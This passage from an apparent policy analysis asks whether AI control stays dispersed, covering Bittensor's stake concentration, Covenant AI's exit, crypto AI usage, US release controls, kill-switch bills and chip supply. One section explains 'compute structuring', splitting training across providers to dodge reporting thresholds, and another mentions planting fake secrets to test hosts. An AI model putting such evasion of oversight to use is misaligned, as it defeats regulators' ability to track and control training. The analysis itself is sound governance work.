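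A lag of a few months is probably short enough for an open system to win a fifth of some markets, especially where the work is routine. It also means an open network does not have to train its own models as long as several companies keep publishing theirs. Mozilla reported that on September 1 the four highest-ranked models on another index were closed and the next four were open. But it also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that outsiders would need to rebuild the model.

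### Improving a model that somebody else published

Dispersed groups can skip the most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text, by starting from a published model. They can then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training favours the attempts that succeed. Most machines only have to run the model and send back its attempts, so they communicate much less than in ordinary training. They can also use a version that is two to five updates old.

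Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2. It started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and collected attempts from more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model, so most of the work could be dispersed. But whoever runs the updating machines still decides what the model learns. Prime Intellect used a central cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

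Reinforcement learning can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 model, but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. A group with a good published model could therefore keep improving it for some time without a new frontier-sized training run.

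Reinforcement learning on pooled machines would give an open network some protection if its main publisher stopped releasing weights. In the earlier example, hosts left with an old model might lose their customers within a year. With this training, they might keep up for longer, particularly in a single field such as customer service, where they could collect many examples of success and failure. They would need money for the chips and someone trusted to run the updates. But competitors could use the same methods on newer and stronger models, so the hosts would eventually need another publisher or a dispersed training run far larger than Covenant-72B's.

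## Whether token-run AI networks keep control dispersed

Pooled training needs money for chips and a way to decide whose work counts. Token-run networks try to provide both without a company in charge, by paying contributors in new tokens and letting token holders judge the work. Bittensor is the largest by market value, and Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-parameter model there. From 2023 to early 2025, a few wallets held most of the voting power in nearly every part of Bittensor. Covenant AI left in April 2026, accusing a Bittensor co-founder of still controlling the network. Few people use token-run networks so far. Seven crypto-linked providers together process about 1% as much text as OpenRouter, an AI marketplace.

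### How Bittensor pays contributors

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate marketplace for one kind of work, such as generating text or renting out computing power. Whoever creates a subnet writes its rules. Miners do the work, and validators score it. The network issues new tokens, called TAO, every 12 seconds. Miners get 41% of the tokens that go to a subnet, validators and their backers get 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Bittensor had 128 subnets, each with up to 256 miners and validators, and paid out about $1.2 million in new tokens a day.

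A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake. To stop validators from overpaying their friends, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and it cuts any higher score to that level. Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 90, 60 and 50 points. Only 40% of the stake supports a score above 60, so the 90 becomes 60. The miner's weighted score is then 57.5 instead of 69.5, and its pay depends on how that compares with other miners' scores.

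This rule works only if nobody has a majority of the stake. A validator with 55% could give a miner zero, and the network would cut everyone else's scores for that miner to zero too. The same validator could give a friend 100 points, and the network wouldn't cut that score.

Validators earn more if they have a larger stake and their scores stay close to the consensus. Rewarding consensus discourages favouritism, but it also gives validators a reason to copy one another. Token holders who do not want to score can delegate their tokens to a validator for a share of its earnings. The validator then votes with the delegated tokens, much as the operator of a Bitcoin pool chooses transactions on its miners' behalf.

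### Who held the stake

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how concentrated this voting power was. They collected 6.66 million daily records of wallets' stakes, rewards and performance from March 2023 to February 12, 2025, covering all 64 subnets that existed at the time. The table summarises their results, with the HHI on its 0-to-1 scale.

| Measure | Mean subnet | Median subnet | Range |
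|---|---|---|---|
| Stake held by the top 1% of wallets | 85% | 90% | 38% to nearly 100% |
| Rewards earned by the top 1% of wallets | 26% | 24% | 12% to 57% |
| Gini coefficient of stake | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 to nearly 1 |
| HHI of stake | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 to nearly 1 |

In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. The wallet counts behind that figure probably include many wallets that had already left, because the data contain 121,567 wallets, while the 64 subnets had room for only 16,384 participants at once if each had 256 places then too. However, when Lui and Sun looked at individual days, the median subnet still needed only about 1–2% of its wallets for a majority, which is three to five wallets in a full subnet.

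The Gini coefficient and the HHI seem to disagree, because 0.98 is close to the maximum and 0.14 is only moderate by American competition standards. Both can describe the same subnet. Suppose seven of 1,000 wallets hold 99% of the stake in equal parts and the other 993 share the remaining 1%. The results are close to the study's averages:

- **HHI** = 7 × (0.99 ÷ 7)² ≈ 0.14, because the small wallets add almost nothing
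- **Gini coefficient** = 0.99 − 0.007 ≈ 0.98, because 0.7% of the wallets hold 99% of the stake

If another 9,000 people opened wallets and committed no tokens, the Gini coefficient would rise to 0.998, but the HHI would stay the same and four of the seven large holders could still outvote everyone else. The high Gini coefficient therefore mostly reflects the large number of tiny wallets.

Neither measure shows how many people were in control. One person can own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it looks. A large validator may vote with tokens delegated by thousands of backers, who can move them elsewhere if they dislike its decisions. Lui and Sun leave the movement of delegated stake for later research.

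### Stake, performance and pay

Stake predicted rewards much better than performance did. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets, compared with about 0.5 between performance and reward. For miners, the figures were 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for performance.

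Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. This is convincing for validators, whose pay depends on stake by design, but less so for miners, because the payment formula uses the validators' stakes and not the miner's own. Miners with high earnings may have large stakes because they kept what they earned. Maymin notes that miners and validators often reinvest their rewards in the same subnet. The measure of miners' performance also comes from validators' scores, so it is not an independent test of the quality of their work.

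Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets. A subnet's HHI, a measure of concentration, had a correlation of −0.67 with its number of wallets and −0.59 with its age. After about six months, the HHI levelled off near 0.08, equivalent to 12 or 13 equal holders. This counts against the view that open networks become more concentrated as they grow, as email did. But subnets with widely spread stake may have attracted more people, and a few holders had a majority of the stake even in some of the largest subnets.

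To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile of wallet stakes. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among several wallets, but each wallet would need its own place in the subnet.

Both researchers work at FLock.io, which develops its own decentralised AI network, so they have a commercial interest in finding faults in Bittensor. They used public blockchain records, which other researchers can check.

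### The new rules of 2025

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among subnets. Bittensor changed this system the day after Lui and Sun's data end. Each subnet now has its own token, which people buy with TAO from an automatic pool. The token's price is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the number of subnet tokens there, and the pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant.

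Suppose a pool contains 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so each token costs 0.1 TAO. If an investor sells 2,500 tokens to the pool, the pool then has 12,500. Its TAO has to fall to 800 to keep the product of the two amounts at 10 million, so the investor receives 200 TAO and the token price drops by 36%, to 0.064 TAO.

At first, subnets with higher token prices received more of the new TAO. Since November 2025, each subnet's share has depended on how much TAO investors have recently put into it, minus what they have taken out. The change moved the decision from 64 validators to anyone with money to invest, but large investors have more influence than small ones.

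Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, studied the new market until March 2026. Subnets that attract investment receive more TAO, which could widen the leaders' advantage. But tokens of the smallest third of subnets gained about 1% a day more than those of the largest third, partly because a given purchase moves the price more in a small pool. Few investors could have profited from this, because trading costs would have exceeded the gains on a $100,000 portfolio. Maymin counts the tokens staked in each subnet but not the people who hold them, so voting power may have become either more widely spread or more concentrated under the new rules than in Lui and Sun's data.

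### Covenant AI's departure

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of punishing Covenant AI to regain control over it. Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

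| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets. | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running, and this affected payments as any other sale would. |
| He took away the team's ability to moderate its discussion channels. | Dare had abandoned the channels himself. Steeves temporarily stopped him from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability. |
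| He shut down the subnets' infrastructure on his own authority. | He was not sure what this meant. |
| He put pressure on the company with large, visible token sales. | The sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the right to trade. |

The two men agree that Steeves sold tokens and temporarily restricted what Dare could do in a channel, but they disagree about Steeves's motives and how much the sales mattered. Under the rules in force since November 2025, a sale takes TAO out of a subnet and so reduces the subnet's share of new tokens. A large investor can therefore cut a project's income without any special authority. Steeves may be right that he has the same trading rights as everyone else, but someone with more tokens can do more with those rights.

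Three people, known as the triumvirate, manage a shared account that authorises upgrades to the network's software. Dare's most serious allegation was that Steeves effectively controls all three and makes changes whenever he likes. Steeves did not address this in the reply that The Block reported, though his silence does not prove it. Whether the allegation is true matters more for decentralisation than who sold which tokens. If one person can change the rules for everyone, Bittensor fails the second condition of the test for 2036, however widely its tokens are spread. It might pass if the three are independent, because the test covers only control by a single party.

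Covenant AI could leave Bittensor because its main product, a model it had already published under an open licence, was easy to copy. It said it would continue decentralised training elsewhere. But leaving meant losing its subnets' place in the network and the owner's 18% share of their new tokens.

The departure also reduced the value of other people's TAO. The price fell by 15% within two hours, from $338 to $285, and was around $262 the next day. The fall from $338 to $262 removed about $750 million from the network's market value, based on the number of tokens implied by Maymin's March figures. Holders could still sell, but only at the lower price. Some users criticised Covenant AI for leaving without warning the people who had backed it.

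Steeves answered with a plan to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens that its owner has locked up. Investors would see well in advance that an owner was preparing to leave, and could move their support to another team. But the plan would also make leaving slower and more expensive for developers, who would lose some of their bargaining power against the people running the network.

### What AI tokens decentralise

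*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compared ten projects, including Bittensor, to find out whether AI tokens decentralise anything. Nine of the ten did all or most of their AI work outside the blockchain, because running a large model on it would be far too slow and expensive. Their blockchains mainly recorded payments, access rights and votes. A customer could check that a payment had gone through, but usually had to trust the computer's owner to run the promised model.

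Mafrur concludes that many projects copied the structure of an ordinary AI company and added a token for payments and voting. They were often slower and harder to use than the large cloud services, and sometimes more expensive. Mafrur grants that blockchains offer public records and some resistance to censorship, but finds that few people outside the crypto world thought these benefits were worth the trouble.

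Since that April 2025 review, developers have worked on ways to check answers. The digital-asset company Galaxy describes a method from a network called Ambient. Before a model chooses each word, it gives a score to every possible next word, and these scores act as a fingerprint of the model. A checker picks a random point in an answer, asks for the scores there, and runs the model for that one step to compare them. If a miner secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, checking 44 different answers this way would have a 99% chance of catching it. Ambient puts the extra work at about 0.1%.

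Such checks could replace much of the trust that customers now place in hosts. However, Ambient makes them practical by having the whole network run the same model, so whoever chooses that model has power over everyone who uses the network.

### How much people use these networks

Usage, measured here in text tokens rather than the tokens people trade, shows how much influence token-run networks have. Seven crypto-linked providers processed 226 billion tokens a day in October, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). The article compares this with the 137 trillion that OpenRouter handled in one week of early September, or almost 20 trillion a day.

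The two numbers come from different months, and OpenRouter was growing quickly. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports a total of 790 trillion tokens for October, nearly 25 times January's total. The seven providers grew 7.5-fold over the same period.

| Text tokens per day | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven crypto-linked providers | About 30 billion | 226 billion |
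| OpenRouter | About 1 trillion | About 25 trillion |
| Providers' volume as a share of OpenRouter's | About 3% | About 0.9% |

Even for the same month, the comparison is rough. The two totals overlap because some of the providers' customers reach them through OpenRouter. EconoTimes also does not name the dataset behind the 226 billion or say whether it includes the providers' direct customers. Galaxy reports that Venice, one of the biggest providers, processed 100 billion text tokens on June 23, ten times as many as it handled through OpenRouter. If the October total left out direct customers and the other providers had the same ratio as Venice, the seven would have processed 2.26 trillion tokens a day, or about 9% of OpenRouter's volume.

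Galaxy's comparison is cleaner because it covers only traffic within OpenRouter. Crypto-linked providers handled between 0.5% and 1% of that traffic in the three months before Galaxy's July report. OpenRouter customers can choose a different host for every request, so a cheaper or better provider should gain customers easily. Galaxy may own some of Venice's tokens, which makes the low figure more believable.

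Most of the growth in the use of open-weight models has gone to hosts without crypto links. These models' share of the text tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 73% in the week of November 9, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Crypto-linked providers largely sell access to open models, yet their volume grew less than a third as much as OpenRouter's. Customers evidently cared more about getting cheap open models than about using a decentralised host.

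Counting text tokens may understate how many people these providers serve. In October, the average request from an AI agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 text tokens, about 24 times as many as the average request from a person. A service that mostly handles private conversations could therefore have a much larger share of requests than of text tokens.

However, a provider with a token is not necessarily decentralised. Venice is a company with ordinary shareholders and raised $65 million from them in June. Its tokens give holders no ownership of the company. One of them, DIEM, entitles its holder to a dollar's worth of AI use every day, but Venice decides how much use a dollar buys. Venice handled 87 billion text tokens a day through OpenRouter in October, so a large part of crypto-linked use goes through a service that would fail the second condition of the test.

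The networks also depend on companies to send them customers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026), an article from a blockchain services company, reports that Chutes, the Bittensor subnet that received the most new tokens, got 20–25% of its daily traffic from OpenRouter. OpenRouter can stop sending traffic to a host immediately. A security researcher recently planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone handling the prompts would misuse the secrets. OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only on hardware designed to keep prompts private (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). Disconnecting the hosts may well have protected users, but a single company made the decision.

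New tokens still pay for much of the work on Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz reports that Targon, a subnet that sells computing power to businesses, expected to earn about $10.4 million a year. At March prices, Bittensor paid out that much in new tokens about every nine days. The number of tokens issued each day halved in December 2025 and should halve again roughly every four years, so by 2034 it would be about a quarter of what it is now. Unless the price of TAO quadruples by then, customers will have to cover more of the cost. Galaxy points out that customers of such networks can often pay in dollars, so more use does not necessarily raise demand for the tokens.

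The seven providers would have to grow about 36% a year faster than a market the size of OpenRouter to reach a fifth of it by the end of 2036. They might have a better chance in a smaller market, such as conversations that users want to keep secret from everyone, including the host. But they will probably have competition there too. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing its own private service.

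## Whether governments spread control over AI or concentrate it

Token-run networks are too small to restrain the large AI companies, so most of the outside pressure on those companies will probably come from governments. Some government measures spread control. The European Union, for example, has made it easier for businesses to leave a cloud provider. Other measures concentrate control, often as a side effect of pursuing security. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from the public. So far, governments have restricted releases much faster than they have helped customers leave their providers.

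### Switching and interoperability rules

The Data Act, an EU law that has applied since September 2025, limits how long a cloud provider can delay a customer who wants to switch to another provider. A contract may require no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. It must also hand over the customer's data in a format that other software can read. From January 12, 2027, it cannot charge for the move. The law covers both rented machines and software that businesses use over the internet, so it probably applies to most AI services.

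The ban on fees will save customers little. Cloud companies typically charge 5 to 9 cents to send out a gigabyte, so moving 100 terabytes costs $5,000 to $9,000. That would add at most 1% to the $900,000 that changing AI systems cost the firm in the earlier example. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already dropped these fees for departing customers in early 2024. The limit on notice periods may matter more now that AI developers have begun to sell commitments lasting several years, although suppliers can still charge a penalty for ending a contract early. Providers can also keep their trade secrets, so an insurer that paid to train a closed model on its old claims could take the claims with it, but probably not the trained model.

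Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year. If the Data Act works, the share of European customers who switch should rise well above that.

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large platforms, called gatekeepers. They must let users change default apps and take their data elsewhere, and must give competing software the same access to a phone's features as their own software gets. Chatbots are not on the Act's list of services, but search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants are, so the European Commission can regulate some AI products through those categories. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify which Android features Google must share with Gemini's rivals, and whether chatbot makers can get Google's search data.

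Choice screens, which ask the owner of a new phone to pick a search engine, have the longest record of any such rule. Russia's competition authority made Google offer one in 2017, and the Russian search engine Yandex's share of searches on Android phones rose by more than ten percentage points within about two years. Google introduced a similar screen in the EU and still kept over 90% of mobile searches there. The screen probably had more effect in Russia because Russians already knew and liked Yandex, while most Europeans had no favourite alternative to Google. The market for AI assistants looks more like Russia's search market because several assistants are good and well known. A choice screen for assistants could therefore move many users, but mostly from one company's closed service to another's.

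### Competition cases

Competition authorities have mostly left the big AI partnerships alone. Britain's authority looked at five of them, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. It decided it had the power to review only Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and it cleared that one. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power and make it harder to switch cloud providers, but the agency did not try to undo any of them.

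The authorities have done more about defaults and bundles. In September 2025, the judge in the US search case barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for search or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google can still pay to be a default, and it has appealed. That month, Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would sell Office more cheaply without its Teams chat program. In October 2025, Australia's competition authority sued Microsoft, alleging that it had added its Copilot assistant to a personal Office subscription, raised the price by 45%, and hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

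European authorities also put pressure on Meta over its ban on rival AI providers in WhatsApp, and in March 2026 Meta offered to let the rivals back in for a year, for a fee. That case moved quickly compared with the US government's search case against Google. The government sued in October 2020 and won remedies almost five years later, a wait about half as long as the time left until the end of 2036.

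### Public computing and national programmes

Several governments buy AI chips so that researchers and small firms do not have to rent them at market prices. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 chips. India's national programme had about 38,000 by late 2025 and rented them out for less than a dollar an hour each. Even if every chip matched an Nvidia H100, India's chips would have provided only 2% as much computing power as OpenAI was using, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Isambard-AI's would have provided 0.3%.

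The EU has larger plans, for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, the five sites would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or about 70% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. But OpenAI will have grown by the time the sites open, and many users will have to share them.

Public machines are therefore unlikely to produce a frontier model, but groups could use them to keep improving an open model after its publisher stopped releasing new versions. But the government that owns the machines would choose who uses them, and it might prefer a national champion. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models and planned to eliminate all but two.

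### From voluntary review to lists of approved users

The United States has moved towards control over releases without passing a law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government access to new models 30 days before public release, with early access for some operators of critical infrastructure, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline proposed 90 days for the government. The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

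The government soon acted much like a licensing authority. It applied export controls, which the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented, to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the controls covered foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. In late June, officials let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*), while OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of companies at the government's request.

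By July, officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models, a decision that developers had previously made themselves, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, agrees with the left-leaning Center for American Progress that the voluntary programme had become licensing in practice. The withdrawal of Fable is strong evidence for their view. Both companies have since released newer models to the public, so the restrictions were temporary.

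This kind of review can help large developers, even unintentionally. The administration finished its detailed framework on August 1 and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source developers because they cannot prepare for a test they have not seen. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

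Large customers may benefit too. In *What the new AI executive order means for businesses that use AI*, the law firm Fenwick expects "trusted partners" to get new models before their competitors, and notes that the criteria for becoming one are undefined.

Six large companies signed a safety accord with Trump on September 29: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, but Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date. The companies also agreed to January dates for standards on controlling their models (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If those standards later become compulsory, smaller developers will have to follow rules that their biggest competitors helped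 to write.

Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies, and it had to withdraw its best models, so the government does not simply protect the leaders.

### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. The controls favour American developers, who can buy more and better chips. They also give Chinese companies a reason to design their own, which could eventually weaken Nvidia's dominance of the chip market. Enforcement has been imperfect, and in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

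Controls on models affect customers directly. A European firm that had built its software on Fable could have lost the model in June through no fault of its own or Anthropic's. Such a firm has good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, because no government can recall a copy stored on the firm's own computers. Export controls may push foreign customers towards open models, many of them Chinese. Open models' share of the text on OpenRouter more than doubled in the year to November 2026, but low prices could explain that just as well.

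### The American bills of late 2026

Three bills in Congress, none of which is law, would replace this improvised system with a permanent one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Control over releases |
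|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and power to block |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and it would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The government could use that power to ban fully automated AI research, making it less likely that one company gains a runaway lead. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. MONITOR would in effect make the administration's current practice official.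 Under a published licensing law, small developers would at least know the rules and could challenge a refusal in court.

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their main requirements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are much lighter than requiring approval before release. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards, partly so that developers wouldn't face rules that differ between states. A small company would find such differences harder to manage than Google would.

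A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which is also not law, conflicts directly with decentralisation. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). In some emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Any system whose developer fully complied would therefore fail the test for 2036. A developer that had published its weights could not comply, because it could not switch off other people's copies.

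### Exemptions and equal duties

Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million regardless of a developer's size. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid this burden on small developers by exempting them, and most have tried to. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and reserved its heavier duties for those above $500 million. A sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), said it dealt only with a "handful of companies".

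Such thresholds should protect a start-up or a university, but they do less for open networks. These networks get many of their models from large companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia, whose revenues are far above any of these limits. If a rule made publishing weights too risky for these companies, exempting small developers would not make up for the loss of their models.

Thresholds based on computing power have a different weakness, which is that they can miss some of the most capable models even when one company does all the training in ordinary data centres. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later modifications. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, including some that were the most capable available when they came out.

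Duties that apply to every developer can also be fair to competitors. If every developer has to wait 30 days before a release, nobody falls further behind. If only open-weight developers had to wait, the 64-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 94 days. But the same duty can be harder on an open developer. A regulator can demand changes to a closed model after approving it but has no control over published weights, so it may want much more evidence before allowing publication. Open models do have one advantage, since ten hosts of the same model could share a single set of tests.

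The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release requirement has force only if the regulator has enough staff to keep up, and counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and the regulator could test only 12 of those 20, eight would be waiting at the end of the first year. Officials would have to choose which models to test first, and the companies with the most customers would have the strongest case for priority.

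Large companies seem to want fewer obligations for themselves. Their lobbying in 2026 does not fit well with the suspicion some people have that large developers want strict rules to keep competitors out. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic circulated its own bill, which was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Rigsby, in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta were among 25 companies that asked the government not to restrict open weights. Several large companies make money when open models spread.

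### Training spread over many sites

Many proposals for controlling AI assume that a powerful model is trained in one huge data centre, which inspectors can find and a government can switch off. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain how new training methods weaken this assumption. They distinguish distributed training, in which one company coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from decentralised training, with which it is often confused, in which many parties contribute machines and nobody coordinates the whole. They found no project that had fully achieved decentralised training.

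Suppose a law requires cloud companies to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A developer that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ could avoid being reported by renting a sixth of the computing power from each of six providers, so that each handles only 2 × 10²⁵. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, much as splitting bank deposits to avoid reports is called "structuring". It used to be impractical because the machines had to exchange data constantly. But when Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could delay the exchanges further to disguise the pattern. The providers could still discover the scheme by comparing their records, but they would need a system for sharing them.

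Rules that count only large buildings would miss smaller projects. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed just one server with eight chips. At about 14 kilowatts per server, 17 participants would have used roughly 240 kilowatts. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, more than 400 times as much.

Covenant-72B also fell below the main computing thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. The table shows how soon after March 2026 dispersed training runs would cross the EU and California thresholds.

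| Threshold | Multiple of Covenant-72B's training | Growing fivefold a year | Growing 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ operations | 21 | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | 210 | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |

These rules could apply to dispersed groups well before 2030 if the groups find enough chips and officials can work out who trained the model.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think fears about tracking are overstated. They told Transformer in 2025 that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, however many sites they spread it over. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases instead of counting their buildings, and long fibre-optic links are hard to hide. Their argument is convincing for frontier training, but less so for reinforcement learning on a published model,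 or for models a year behind the frontier that are still dangerous in the wrong hands.

Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to keep their lead, because they can adopt any method that dispersed groups invent. They also think export controls on chips will remain useful, since the new methods change where computing happens but do not reduce how much a model needs.

People who fear concentrated power have reason to worry both that these rules leave gaps and that they could reach too far. A large company could use distributed training to stay below a limit meant for it. But if governments responded by checking the identity of everyone who rents a few chips, they might discourage the volunteers and small firms who could build alternatives to large companies. Kryś and colleagues see benefits in such alternatives, including wider access to AI and models trained on data that its owners will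 not hand over.

People who fear dangerous models worry that there may be nobody to hold responsible. The SAFE bill would make the developer liable for harm, and the AI Kill Switch Act would direct shutdown orders to the developer. Covenant AI could have received such an order during its training run, because it chose the model's design and ran the project. In a network where the participants checked one another's work and no company was in charge, an official would have nobody to give the order to. Having no company in charge would let such a network pass the second condition of the test, but it would also make most of the laws that Congress is considering ineffective against it.

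Governments could instead place duties on hosts. Kryś and colleagues note that running an open-weight model for many users still takes specialised chips, mostly in data centres with known owners. A government could order those owners to stop serving a dangerous model without requiring its publisher to keep a way to shut it off. Whether the system remained decentralised would then depend on where the hosts were. If ten hosts served equal numbers of users and six were in the United States, the US government could cut off most users. No single government could do that if four were in the United States, three in Europe and three in Asia.

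## Whether many competing systems mean dispersed control

Even hosts on three continents might all depend on chips from the same factory, and rival models can make the same mistakes. Some people who fear concentrated power also think dispersed power could be just as dangerous once AI becomes far more capable.

### Shared suppliers

Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC needs machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore still depends on TSMC.

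Developers with separate suppliers would rarely fail together. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing their chip supply in a given year, all five would lose it in the same year about once in 3.2 million years. If they all relied on one factory with a 1% chance of closing each year, all five would lose their supply about once a century.

A chipmaker has less power than a cloud company, because it cannot take back chips it has sold. But if a developer's computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year, as the world's has, a year without new chips would leave it with 40% of what it expected. If every developer lost the same share, their relative positions would not change, but a manufacturer with too few chips, or a government giving it orders, could harm competition by choosing which developers to supply first.

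Some developers rent computing power from their competitors, as Anthropic does from SpaceX and from Google, which also owns shares in Anthropic. A supplier that cut off a successful rival would lose a large customer, and other developers would hesitate to depend on it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before, so suppliers have a strong reason to keep their customers. A developer that rents equal amounts from four suppliers would lose only a quarter of its capacity if one of them cut it off.

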